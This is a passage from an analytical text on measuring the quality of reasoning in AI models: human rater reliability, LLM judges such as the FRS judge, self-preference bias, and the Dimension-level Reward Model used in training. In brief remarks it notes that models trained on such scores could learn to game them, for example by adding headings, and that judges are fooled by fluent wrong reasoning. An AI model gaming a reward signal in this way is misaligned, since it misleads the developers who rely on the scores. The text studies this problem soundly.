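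Student essays are a useful comparison, since people have been marking them for a long time. Li and Ng (2024), in *ICLE++*, collected ratings for 1,006 persuasive essays by university students learning English. Two annotators rated each essay on ten traits and then on overall quality, from 1 to 4 in half-points. Li and Ng measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but treats a near miss as less serious than a large disagreement. Some of the results:

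| | Alpha | Same score | More than half a point apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.755 | 59% | 5% |
| Cohesion (linking words and phrases) | 0.668 | 58% | 7% |
| Prompt adherence | 0.615 | 49% | 19% |
| Coherence | 0.602 | 48% | 12% |

Coherence had the lowest agreement of all the traits. The word is used more loosely here, to mean the transitions between ideas rather than whether each step's premises have been established. Li and Ng suggest that a reader can see whether linking words are present, but has to interpret the essay to decide whether its ideas are connected.

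Annotators disagreed even about prompt adherence, which seems easy to judge and is close to what a quality score would measure as focus. One essay prompt stated that the prison system is outdated and that society should not punish criminals. Some annotators gave high marks to essays that covered only one of these claims, and others wanted both. The annotators settled on a rule after discussing the problem, which suggests that the disagreement came partly from an incomplete definition.

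The annotators agreed most on overall quality, so narrow criteria aren't always more reliable than broad ones. They may have agreed more on it because they had already rated ten traits before giving the overall score. If they were in effect averaging those ten judgements, their errors would partly cancel out. These annotators were also unusually consistent, because Li and Ng hired the six out of more than 30 applicants whose practice scores were closest to the expected ones.

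Another approach is to ask raters only to find faults. *Help improve reasoning evaluation in intelligence*, a post by the Melbourne group, announces a trial of a "Reasoning Stress Test", in which raters look for particular types of flaw instead of grading every virtue on the official scale. This should be quicker and should suit traces in which most steps are fine, but it doesn't measure how good the rest of the reasoning is.

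### Judging the conclusion instead of the argument

Even when raters agree, they may not be rating the reasoning. Two biases are particularly relevant because they involve judging an argument by its conclusion or a decision by its outcome.

People are more likely to accept an argument if they believe its conclusion, whether or not the argument is good. Psychologists call this belief bias. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the Conflict between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*, gave people short arguments and asked whether the conclusion followed logically from the premises. The arguments varied in whether they were valid and whether the conclusion was believable.

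One of the valid arguments had the premises "no nutritional things are inexpensive" and "some vitamin tablets are inexpensive". It follows that some vitamin tablets are not nutritional, though most people would doubt it. An invalid argument had the premises "no addictive things are inexpensive" and "some cigarettes are inexpensive", and the conclusion "some addictive things are not cigarettes". The conclusion is obviously true, but the premises only establish that some cigarettes are not addictive, so every addictive thing could still be a cigarette.

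Across three experiments, people accepted the following shares of the conclusions:

| | Believable | Unbelievable |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid | 71% | 10% |

People accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones in both columns, so logic did have an effect. But they accepted more invalid arguments with believable conclusions than valid arguments with unbelievable ones. They were also much better at telling valid from invalid arguments when they doubted the conclusion (a 46-point gap in acceptance rates) than when they believed it (18 points). This is a problem for finding flaws in traces with correct answers, because the rater has the least reason to be suspicious of them.

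Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles and their results. In one case, a doctor decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. In one version he survives, and in another he dies.

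Baron and Hershey asked students to rate a doctor's thinking in two versions of a case, one in which the patient lived and one in which the patient died. The doctor knew the same things and made the same choice in both, so the decision was equally good, but students rated the thinking as better when the patient lived. Baron and Hershey found this pattern across five studies, even though the students who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't count.

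The experiment doesn't apply perfectly to reasoning traces. The patient's death was bad luck and gave no evidence about the doctor's reasoning, whereas a wrong answer to a maths problem proves that the trace contains an error. A rater who sees a wrong answer is therefore right to look harder for errors. A correct answer is much weaker evidence of good reasoning, because a trace can reach it by luck or from memory, so the bias does the most harm when the answer is correct.

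Many rating studies risk letting the correct answer influence how people judge the reasoning. In *Long Listening Thoughts*, the correct answer was marked on the screen while students judged the reasoning. The instructions told them to judge validity independently of the answer, but the outcome influenced Baron and Hershey's students even though they believed they should ignore it. Judge models have a similar weakness. When Yeadon and colleagues labelled wrong answers as correct, the judges missed far more errors.

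### Reliable ratings of the wrong thing

Ratings are reliable if repeated ratings of the same thing give the same result. They are valid if they measure what they are meant to measure, which is a different sense of "valid" from the one used for a step in an argument.

Ratings can be reliable without being valid. Suppose several raters are meant to grade the reasoning in the three pencil traces, but they all just check whether the answer is 14. They all pass the sound trace and the lucky trace, and fail the misread one. Their agreement is perfect, with a kappa of 1, but they have only reproduced the answer key. If one of them started reading the steps and failed the lucky trace, the group's ratings would become less reliable but more valid.

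A simple model makes the difference clearer:

rating = quality of the reasoning + error that all raters share + error of this rater

Averaging the scores of k raters divides the variance of their individual errors by k but doesn't reduce the error they share. Reliability statistics can't separate shared error from quality, since both make raters agree. The reliability of 0.90 for fifteen raters of intelligence reports therefore means that another fifteen similar people would give similar scores, not that 90% of the variation in scores reflects the quality of the reasoning.

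That study shows signs of shared error. The raters complained that the scale encouraged box-ticking. One said that "it rewarded just putting headings and separating information", and another described a high-scoring report that didn't address the question. Raters also felt that the scale penalized authors more for explaining their uncertainty incorrectly than for not explaining it at all. Training a model to raise these scores would quickly teach it to add headings and to leave its uncertainty unexplained.

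Checking validity requires an independent measure of quality, and van Gelder points out that no gold standard exists for intelligence reports. The companion study used the next best measure, the average rating by members of the research team, who knew the problems and their solutions well. The novices' scores correlated with these ratings at 0.29 before the practice exercise and 0.61 after it. This is encouraging, but because the raters knew the solutions, their ratings may have partly reflected whether the answer was right.

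Unreliable ratings also make it harder to test a quality score. If one rater's reliability is 0.366, even a score that captured everything the raters have in common would correlate with that rater's ratings at only about √0.366, or 0.6. The limit rises to about 0.78 with three raters and about 0.95 with fifteen. A modest correlation with human ratings might therefore come from noisy raters rather than a bad score. Adding raters would settle which it is, but they could still be judging the wrong thing.

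### Pairwise comparison and pooled raters

Defenders of human ratings can reply that clear criteria, direct comparison of two traces, and several raters would fix these problems. Agreement was very high in at least one study. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated traces in which an investigator works out who is lying in Avalon, a game with hidden teams. A judge model chose between two candidate traces for each round of play. Two people who didn't know the players' secret roles then checked the choices, and they agreed with each other and with the judge at kappas of 0.92 to 0.94.

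So people can agree almost perfectly on which of two reasoning traces is better, and the 50% agreement in *Long Listening Thoughts* isn't a general limit. The tasks were very different, though. The Avalon traces have a fixed format, with a hypothesis and a level of suspicion for each player, and raters can check them against a written record of votes and missions. The audio traces were free text about sounds, and one trace in each pair extended the other. The Avalon raters seem to have agreed more because they had a definite question and a record to check against. Side-by-side comparison can't explain the difference, since both studies used it.

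Pooling raters works well when individuals agree a little, as they did on the intelligence reports. It doesn't help when they don't agree at all, because the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of zero for any number of raters when r is zero. If a hundred students had voted on each audio pair and agreed no better than the original two, the longer trace would have won nearly every time by about 65 votes to 35. Those votes would reflect only a general taste for longer traces, even though they would look like a clear verdict on each pair. Kim and colleagues describe their 65% as a tendency, not a consensus.

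Pooling human raters is also far too slow to provide a training reward. The raters of intelligence reports rated 16 reports a day. DeepSeek's R1-Zero produced more than five million traces during training, and rating each one three times at that pace would take about a million working days. Even at ten times the pace, it would take about 100,000. Human ratings can therefore validate a score or provide examples to train a scorer, but a judge model or reward model has to do the scoring during training. Averaging several runs of the same judge reduces random variation but not the judge's biases. Using several different judges should help more, if they don't all make the same mistakes.

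## Filtered Reasoning Score: do separate criteria measure separate things?

Human raters are too slow to score the millions of traces in a training run, so a judge model usually scores them. Most judges grade several criteria at once, and developers average the grades into one number. This makes sense if each grade adds information, but if a single overall judgment of the trace determines every grade, four grades provide no more information than one.

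The Filtered Reasoning Score (FRS) is a good case for examining whether separate criteria measure separate things, because Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) published both the judge's instructions and the correlations between its grades in *Filtered Reasoning Score*. They designed FRS to compare models, though they suggest that it could also become a training target.

### How the score works

The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, reads the question, the trace and the correct answer. It then gives a grade from 1 to 5 on each of four criteria:

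- Faithfulness: the reasoning is consistent, stays on the problem and takes no hidden shortcuts.
- Coherence: each step flows clearly from the one before.
- Utility: every step helps to solve the problem, and the calculations are correct.
- Factuality: the claims are accurate and grounded in the problem.

"Faithfulness" here has nothing to do with whether the trace reflects the process that produced the answer. "Factuality" is close to what earlier sections called groundedness. The four grades combine into one number between 0 and 1:

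reasoning score = average of (grade − 1) ÷ 4 over the four criteria

Many systems generate several traces and use the one the model is most confident in, so FRS filters out less confident traces before the judge grades any. The model being evaluated writes 16 traces for each question. Pathak and colleagues measure its confidence in a trace by averaging the probabilities it gave to the 10% of words it was least sure of. They pool all the model's traces on a benchmark, keep the most confident 10%, and have the judge grade a random 50 of those. FRS is the average reasoning score of those 50 traces, multiplied by 100.

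Judging about 13,500 traces cost $12. At that price, judging the five million traces from R1-Zero's training would cost about $5,000, or more if the traces were longer.

The nine open models in the study rank very differently by FRS than by accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B came first on accuracy, averaged over six benchmarks, but seventh on FRS. FRS also reflects more than whether answers are correct. Among their most confident traces, Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning was right 79.3% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 77.1%, but their FRS scores were 69.7 and 88.5.

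Phi-4-Reasoning lost points because it often solved the problem and then got stuck in a loop. When asked how many pages a day Frank reads if he finishes a 249-page book in 3 days, it correctly calculated 83, then repeated variations of "I'll produce final answer" for about 8,600 characters. Repeated text is easy to predict, so the loop made the model look more confident. The judge gave this trace 2 for faithfulness, 1 for coherence, 1 for utility and 5 for factuality, for an overall score of 0.31.

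### Three grades that move together

Across the 54 combinations of model and benchmark, the rank correlations between the grades for faithfulness, coherence and utility ranged from 0.90 to 0.98, where 1 means exactly the same order. Factuality correlated less strongly with the other three, at 0.35 to 0.61. Ranking the models by faithfulness alone gives almost the same order as using all four grades (a correlation of 0.994).

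The three grades may reflect one underlying quality, since a capable model makes fewer mistakes, skips fewer steps and digresses less. The models ranged from weak to fairly strong, and the benchmarks from grade-school arithmetic to graduate-level science. Differences that large could make all three grades rise and fall together even if the judge applied each criterion properly.

The judge may instead have made one overall assessment and used it to grade several criteria. Psychologists call this the halo effect when human raters do it. In one trace from the study, the model had to find the greatest common factor of 6432 and 132 and add 11. It first found a factor of 4, got 12 by another method, rechecked the conflicting results, and correctly answered 23. The judge gave the trace a 2 on all four criteria. Each 2 is defensible, since the trace contains an early error and a lot of repetition.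 But a judge that marked down messy traces on every criterion would give the same grades, and the messy part of this trace is where the model corrected its mistake.

The instructions make the two explanations harder to tell apart because the criteria overlap, so even a judge that followed them perfectly would produce correlated grades. A skipped step lowers the grade for both faithfulness ("logical leaps without justification") and coherence ("missing connecting logic"). The description of a 4 for faithfulness also includes the words "overall coherent".

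The halo effect can't be total, since the judge gave Frank's looping trace full marks for factuality and almost none on the other three criteria. For those three, the evidence fits either explanation.

Either way, the average counts much the same thing three times. A smooth trace built on an invented fact could get 5, 5, 5 and 1, for a score of 0.75, while Frank's trace got 0.31 with every fact right. For a reader who needs to rely on the content, Frank's trace should score higher.

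### How to tell the explanations apart

More correlations of this kind wouldn't settle the question. A better experiment would start with good traces, damage one property at a time, and have the judge grade each damaged trace on every criterion.

In the pencil problem, removing "2 × 5 = 10 given away" should lower only the coherence grade, and adding "Pencils contain graphite" should lower only focus. Changing the number of pencils given away from 10 to 5, and adjusting the last line to match, should lower only groundedness. The judge is applying separate criteria if each change mainly affects the matching grade, but grading an overall impression if every change lowers all the grades by similar amounts. The experiment would need definitions of the criteria that don't overlap.

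An easier test is to ask for each grade in a separate conversation, so that the judge's other grades can't influence it. A large drop in the correlations would mean that grading everything together had inflated them. If they didn't drop, that would prove little, because the judge could form the same impression each time.

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) ran something close to the damage experiment in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. They put four true but irrelevant statements, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, at the start of traces and had LLM judges decide whether the final answer was correct. The answers didn't change, and 44.8% of them were right. GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of the answers with the original traces but only 18.4% with the irrelevant statements added. DeepSeek-V3.1's acceptance rate fell from 24.4% to 1.0%. Strange text is some reason to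 suspect that a model has malfunctioned, but not enough to reject nearly every answer. The fault in focus also affected the verdicts on correctness, as the halo explanation predicts.

A model's judgements of "good" and "true" also seem to share an internal signal. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) recorded a model's internal activity while it decided whether to support various value statements, and found the direction in which that activity varied most. Positions along this direction correlated at 0.995 with positions along another direction, derived from true and false claims about alphabetical order. When the researchers pushed the activity along the first direction, the model changed its verdicts and often invented reasoning to support the new ones.

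A shared signal would easily explain a halo, but it may be little more than a general tendency to agree or disagree. These were also verdicts on single statements, not grades on several criteria. And if one signal controlled all the FRS grades, the factuality grade would have changed along with the others.

The same study contains the best evidence here that a judge *can* keep criteria apart. The altered models often wrote traces that were consistent but false, such as arguing that "ice" comes before "house" because "i" comes before "h". Lu and colleagues needed a judge that could recognize false facts and consistent logic in the same trace. They compared its ratings with expert annotations of 120 responses, and Cohen's kappa was:

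- 0.87 for factual correctness
- 0.83 for logical consistency
- 0.62 for reasoning structure, meaning how well organized the reasoning was

The first two figures are very good, and a judge that gave one overall impression would struggle to reach both if many of the 120 responses were of this mixed kind. The figures are probably a little high, because the team tried three judges and kept the one that agreed best with the experts. The tasks were also easy, mainly alphabetical order and yes-or-no factual questions, and a judge that knows the alphabet can easily spot the false step about "i" and "h".

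### When the judge sees the answer

The FRS judge's prompt includes the correct answer, which wouldn't be available for a question without an answer key. This is reasonable for comparing models on benchmarks, where a key always exists. But we can't tell from the reported scores or the tests of the judge's reliability how well it would grade without one.

The human check has the same limitation, because the annotators also saw the correct answer. Ten annotators each graded 50 traces on the four criteria. The judge's grades were within one point of theirs 78% of the time, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Two raters picking grades at random on a five-point scale would be within one point of each other 52% of the time, so the correlation is more convincing evidence of agreement than the 78%. Only one person graded each trace, so the study doesn't measure how closely two people would have agreed.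 Both the judge and the annotators may also have marked traces down for missing the correct answer.

Judges can detect faulty solutions much better when they have the correct answer. In Yeadon and colleagues' study, the share of faulty physics solutions that judges flagged was 27 percentage points higher with the true answer than with no answer.

Newer work still gives judges the correct answer. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (Han, Shan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Attention Process Reward Model (APRM), a small network that scores a model's internal activity instead of its text. Its inputs include attention maps, which record how much the model draws on each earlier word as it writes. To check that these scores reflect good reasoning, the team compared them with grades from a judge model, GLM-5.1. The judge's prompt contains the "gold final answer", states whether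 the reasoning trace reached it, and then instructs the judge, "Do not simply map final correctness to a high score."

Besides relying on that instruction, Han and colleagues calculated the correlations separately for traces with correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that only rewarded correctness couldn't have produced them. Among correct traces, APRM's scores correlated with the judge's overall grade at 0.40 for one model and 0.36 for another. The relationship is real but modest. A judge without the answer might have graded the traces differently.

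Training APRM also requires the answer key. The network learns from pairs of traces for the same question, one with a correct answer and one with an incorrect answer, to score the trace with the correct answer higher. Reading a model's internal activity therefore doesn't remove the need for a key.

Han and colleagues then added APRM's score to an answer-based reward. Across five comparisons on small Qwen models, the share of maths problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose by an average of 2.88 percentage points. The average accuracy of a single attempt rose by only about 0.8 points. Both figures measure whether answers are correct, so they don't show whether the reasoning improved.

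### Grading a problem the judge can't solve

Without an answer key, a judge has to rely on its own knowledge and the reasoning trace. Tu and colleagues tested how the trace affects its judgment. They sampled 500 questions from each of four datasets, two factual and two mathematical, and had models answer them with written reasoning. Judge models then said whether they were certain each answer was correct, once with only the answer and once with the reasoning as well.

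The clearest results are for Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions. The table shows the share of *wrong* answers that each judge accepted, calculated from the published figures.

| Judge | Qwen3-8B's answers, no reasoning | Qwen3-8B's answers, with reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers, no reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
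| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

Reasoning from Qwen3-8B, a small model, misled the small judge but helped two of the stronger judges find errors. Weak judges were convinced by self-checks that added no new evidence. In one trace, Qwen3-8B named the wrong woman as the girl in a Green Day video, wrote "Let me make sure", and then confirmed the name.

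DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning misled every judge, including DeepSeek-V3.1 itself. The judges had rejected most of its wrong answers when they saw the answers alone, but seeing the reasoning led them to reverse correct verdicts. Tu and colleagues suspect that the reasoning looked more plausible and better structured.

A judge can check the steps of a mathematical solution, but this makes mathematics safer only if the judge does so. On a set of 70 correct and 70 incorrect answers to competition problems, GPT-4o accepted 1 of the incorrect answers without reasoning and 6 with it, while DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 58 and 61.

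These verdicts are only on answers, but Tu and colleagues argue that a judge that can't tell whether an answer is right is also unlikely to grade the reasoning reliably. Their reason is that checking a chain of steps usually takes more skill than checking its conclusion. They didn't measure this, and the argument is weaker for criteria such as redundancy, since a judge can notice that a trace repeats itself without knowing who appeared in a music video.

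The judges also had to give a verdict immediately, without reasoning. Solving the problem first, as He and colleagues told GPT-4 to do, would probably make them harder to fool, but only on problems they can solve.

### Do judges favour their own reasoning?

A model may also grade its own work too generously. To measure this, researchers have to separate favouritism from the possibility that the model's work really is better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, did so by collecting human ratings of 5,364 responses from nine models and having the same nine models judge them. In simplified form, their model is:

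judge's score = judge's leniency + slope × human score + bonus if the response is the judge's own

If the slope is 0.8, the bonus is 0.25 and the leniency is zero, a response that humans rate at 0.5 gets 0.65 from the model that wrote it and 0.40 from another judge.

The real bonuses were far smaller. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own responses a bonus of around 0.02, but average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0, so even a bonus this small could change which model came first. The bonus also varied by criterion. For the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was unusually large for logical correctness. For Mistral Large, it was largest for faithfulness to the input. Llama 3 8B penalised its own responses on that criterion.

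The differences between criteria are less certain than the overall effect, because the human ratings were noisy. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.47 for helpfulness and completeness but only 0.14 for whether the arguments followed logically. Noisy ratings only partly correct for real differences in quality, so some of a good model's advantage can look like favouritism. The judgements date from November 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

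Self-preference matters most when a judge compares different models. GRPO only compares traces from the same model, so if a judge adds 0.02 to every trace's score, the group's average also rises by 0.02 and the advantages stay the same. The bonus affects training only if some traces get a larger bonus than others, for example because they are closer to the judge's own style.

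## The Dimension-level Reward Model: training on confidence, relevance and coherence

Unlike the FRS judge, which sees the correct answer, a score proposed in October 2025 by researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese technology company Tencent needs no correct answers, by their account. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) call it the Dimension-level Reward Model (DRM) in *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*. Despite its name, it is a weighted sum of three scores, for confidence, relevance and coherence. They also trained models to increase it, a step that Golovneva and colleagues had left to future work with ROSCOE.

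### How the three scores work

Confidence comes from the probabilities that the model gave to its own words as it wrote them:

confidence = average log-probability of the words in the reasoning + total log-probability of the words in the answer

The logarithm of a probability is 0 for a word that is certain and more negative for a less likely one, so scores closer to 0 mean more confidence. Averaging the logarithms over the reasoning avoids penalizing a trace just for exploring at length. Summing them over the answer, however, gives longer answers lower scores. If each word has a probability of 0.9, a one-word answer contributes −0.11 and a five-word answer −0.53.

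The confidence score measures only how certain the model was, and its certainty can be high even when what it writes is false. Wang, Su and colleagues introduce the score as a check that the reasoning stays faithful to the question and any supporting documents, but the formula doesn't compare the trace with either.

Relevance measures how well the reasoning follows from the question, matches any supplied documents, and supports the trace's own answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Qwen3-8B-Reranker, a model made for sorting search results, rates each of these three links, and the ratings combine into one score. In the pencil problem, the trace that misreads the question correctly gets 19 from "24 − 5", so it should score well on the link between reasoning and answer.

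To score coherence, Wang, Su and colleagues used an existing 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward-Multilingual. It takes the question, any documents and the reasoning as input, and outputs a single number. They treat this number as a measure of logical consistency, fluency and overall text quality, which is much broader than whether the reasoning has established everything it relies on.

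### Combining the scores

The three scores have different scales, so DRM normalizes each one within the group of traces for the same question, using the same formula as GRPO's advantage, then adds them up:

DRM = 0.1 × confidence + 0.2 × relevance + 0.7 × coherence

Here is the calculation for the sound and misread pencil traces, using invented scores. The misread trace scores higher on confidence and slightly higher on relevance, but the sound trace receives the higher reward.

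| | Sound | Misread | Sound, normalized | Misread, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (weight 0.1) | −0.40 | −0.25 | −1 | +1 |
| Relevance (weight 0.2) | 0.70 | 0.80 | −1 | +1 |
| Coherence (weight 0.7) | 6.0 | 2.0 | +1 | −1 |
| DRM | | | +0.4 | −0.4 |

For coherence, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, so the sound trace gets (6 − 4) ÷ 2 = +1. With two traces, each dimension's scores normalize to +1 and −1, whatever the size of the gap between them. The trace with the higher coherence score therefore always gets the higher total, because coherence has more weight than the other two dimensions combined.

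In a larger group, the other scores can outweigh coherence when the gap in coherence is small. For example, a trace that is 0.2 standard deviations ahead of another on coherence and 1 behind on relevance gains 0.14 and loses 0.20, so its total is lower if their confidence is equal.

### Which score finds the correct answers

To test DRM, Wang, Su and colleagues sampled several traces for each question, kept the one with the highest score and checked its answer. The questions came from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for testing reward models. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one good response and three bad ones. In the DRM version, a model is given a prompt with two responses, reasons about them and answers "1" or "2" for the better one, so guessing would be right half the time.

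The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three models, each with about 8 billion parameters.

| Trace selected by | Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 67.17 | 63.46 | 84.87 |
| Confidence | 65.44 | 63.10 | 83.20 |
| Relevance | 72.32 | 66.76 | 85.10 |
| Coherence | 78.55 | 76.35 | 85.54 |
| All three, equal weights | 77.45 | 75.11 | 85.01 |
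| All three, weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 78.57 | 76.16 | 85.65 |

For Llama, coherence alone gains 11.38 points over random choice and the full formula gains 11.40, a difference of one question in 5,000. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, adding confidence and relevance makes the result slightly worse. Selecting by confidence is worse than picking at random for all three models. Almost all of the benefit in this test comes from the reward model, although Wang, Su and colleagues conclude that the three scores capture complementary aspects of reasoning.

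The weights came from a grid search, which tries many combinations on a validation set and keeps the best. The paper doesn't define "best", but it discusses the search alongside answer accuracy, and an appendix lists the best weights in a table of answer accuracy. So the search almost certainly used correct answers. This probably didn't matter much, because coherence alone performs close to the full formula.

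The best weights also depend on the task and the model. The team repeated the test on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. The best weights for confidence, relevance and coherence were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for Llama, and 0.7, 0.3 and 0 for Qwen3-8B. Wang, Su and colleagues say the best weights "differ slightly" between models, but this understates the variation, since coherence goes from 70% of the formula to zero. They are right that the fixed weights still work about as well. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was between 63.4% and 64.6% whichever score was used for selection, compared with 63.6% for random choice.

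### What the reward model already knows

As with ROSCOE, knowledge of correct answers can enter through training. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) introduced the NVIDIA reward model in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, for which they collected human judgements on more than 40,000 pairs of responses. For the multilingual version, they trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the 8,063 pairs in languages other than English, leaving out ties. The model learns to give the response people preferred a higher score than the other one.

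The annotators' instructions rank the grounds for preferring a response. Overall helpfulness comes first, then correctness and completeness, and only then coherence and clarity. Annotators could search the internet to check facts. They also rated the coherence of each response separately from 1 to 5, but the reward model learned from the overall preferences instead. (In NVIDIA's instructions for a related reward model, the example of a good response is "1+1=2" and the example of a bad one is "1+1=3".)

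So the score that DRM uses for coherence should contain a lot of information about correctness, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues' own tests show that it does. On JudgeBench, where a judge again has to pick the correct response from two options, the multilingual reward model was right 82.1% of the time in maths, 71.4% in logical reasoning, 66.2% in general knowledge and 59.5% in coding, without seeing the answers.

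The selection test suits this reward model unusually well because the model was trained to predict which of two responses people prefer, and the test questions ask which of two responses is better. The formula leaves the final "1" or "2" out of the reward model's input, but a trace usually ends with a statement of which response is better. The reward model could therefore give high scores to traces that pick the response it would itself rate higher, whatever the quality of their reasoning. The scores alone can't show how often this happened.

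A developer with a good reward model and no answer key can still use this method to pick better traces. But the result is weak evidence that coherence, in the sense of a logical and consistent argument, predicts correct answers, because part of Llama's accuracy gain probably came from the scores of a model almost nine times its size. Training a reward model only on the separate coherence ratings would be a better test.

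### Training on preference pairs

Wang, Su and colleagues then used DRM to train the models. Each model wrote 20 traces per question, and the team paired the traces with the highest and lowest DRM scores. They trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring trace, using Direct Preference Optimization plus a term that makes the preferred trace itself more likely. For comparison, they trained models on answer-based pairs, each with a random correct trace and a random incorrect one, and on completely random pairs.

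All the training questions in the main experiment came from RewardBench 2, so the tasks in the 19 test sets, which include maths, code and science, are mostly quite different. The table shows Llama's accuracy on Math500, a set of competition maths problems, and its average accuracy across all 19 sets, calculated from the published results.

| Training pairs | Math500 | Average of 19 test sets |
|---|---|---|
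| None (untrained) | 39.6 | 44.5 |
| Random | 41.4 | 45.5 |
| Answer-based | 43.4 | 46.7 |
| Highest and lowest DRM score | 48.4 | 49.4 |
| Random, wrong answers only | 40.0 | 45.2 |
| Highest and lowest DRM score, wrong answers only | 48.4 | 49.1 |

The last row is the best evidence for DRM. Every trace in that training set reached the wrong answer, so the score couldn't have separated good traces from bad ones by whether their answers were correct. Llama still improved as much on Math500 as it did with the full set, and almost as much on average. The high-scoring traces must differ from the low-scoring ones in something other than the final answer, and learning that difference helps on other tasks.

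That could be better reasoning. A trace can contain several accurate observations and still end with the wrong response chosen, and the reward model may detect those observations. It could also be something simpler, such as staying on the task, finishing the comparison or using a clear format.

R1-Distill-Llama-8B's results suggest that the simpler explanation matters. Before training, the model solved 70.5% of the high-school competition problems in AMC23 but only 66.7% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K. It was therefore probably losing marks on GSM8K for something other than its maths, such as unreadable or unfinished answers. In a second experiment, the team trained it on HotpotQA trivia questions with DRM pairs, and its GSM8K score rose to 86.4%. The trivia questions are unlikely to have taught it that much arithmetic.

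The answer-based pairs in the main experiment were also a weak baseline. When there are only two possible answers, many correct traces are lucky guesses. If Llama solved 34% of the questions and guessed on the rest, it would get about 67% right, which matches its actual score, and about half of its correct traces would be guesses. DRM also had the advantage of choosing the best and worst of 20 traces, while the answer-based method picked at random from the correct traces and from the incorrect ones.

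Lucky guesses are much rarer on HotpotQA, where the model has to write the answer. When the training questions came from HotpotQA, DRM pairs still beat answer-based pairs by 1.8 to 3.2 points on average across the 19 test sets, so guessing doesn't explain the whole lead. Results were less favourable on HotpotQA itself, with documents supplied. DRM pairs did clearly better for Llama (40.8% against 35.1%), but answer-based pairs were slightly ahead for R1-Distill-Llama-8B (37.5% against 37.2%) and Qwen3-8B (40.3% against 38.8%). Qwen3-8B scored higher than either, 40.5%, with no extra training.

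### Training on one score at a time

The team also trained each model on confidence, relevance or coherence alone. The averages below are for training on RewardBench 2 and were again calculated from the published results for all 19 test sets.

| | Untrained | Confidence | Relevance | Coherence | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.5 | 44.4 | 40.9 | 47.4 | 49.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54.2 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 55.8 | 57.2 |
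| Qwen3-8B | 68.5 | 68.2 | 70.0 | 69.4 | 70.9 |

These results support combining the three dimensions much better than the selection test does. Coherence alone provides a bit over half of the gain for Llama, and the combination beats coherence alone on average for every model. On Math500, Llama reaches 45.8% with coherence alone and 48.4% with all three. The selection test may show less benefit because it depends only on the top-ranked trace, while each training pair also needs a trace from the bottom of the ranking. Relevance and confidence may help identify clearly bad traces.

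The relevance results also show that a selection test doesn't reliably predict the effect of training. Picking traces by relevance raised Llama's accuracy by 5 points, but training on relevance lowered its average by almost 4. Its score on DROP, the reading comprehension set, fell from 56.9% to 27.6%, and its score on predicting the output of short programs (Cruxeval) fell from 50.4% to 32.4%. The result for Llama did not hold for Qwen3-8B, where relevance was the best of the three scores to train on.

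The team also compared DRM with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary reward model that had the highest average in Malik and colleagues' published ranking. Llama reached 42.6% on Math500 with pairs chosen by Skywork and 48.4% with pairs chosen by DRM. But Skywork has 8 billion parameters and DRM's reward model has 70 billion, so the comparison can't show whether the gain came from splitting the score into dimensions or from using a larger model. With pairs chosen by the larger model's coherence score alone, Llama already reached 45.8%.

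### Reinforcement learning with the answer attached

Reinforcement learning gives a model more opportunity to exploit the score than preference training on a fixed set of traces does. Wang, Su and colleagues used GRPO, again on RewardBench 2, with 16 traces per question. They compared an answer-based reward, DRM, and the sum of the two.

However, these runs did use correct answers. According to an appendix, the team attached the correct answer to the reasoning before the judge scored it, "to make better use of ground truth answers". The appendix makes no exception for the runs that the paper describes as having "reasoning supervision only". If a trace favours response 2 but is followed by the answer "1", the judge has an obvious reason to score it low. The preference experiments don't have this problem, but the reinforcement learning results can't support the claim that DRM works without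 an answer key.

Even with this help, the results are mixed:

| | Untrained | Answer-based reward | DRM | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Math500 | 39.6 | 40.8 | 38.0 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA (expert-level science) | 48.0 | 43.9 | 57.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, RM-Bench (choosing the better response) | 85.4 | 85.6 | 72.8 | 83.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, average of 19 | 44.5 | 45.4 | 45.4 | 47.5 |
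| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, average of 19 | 54.2 | 55.4 | 55.3 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, average of 19 | 68.5 | 68.4 | 69.6 | 70.2 |

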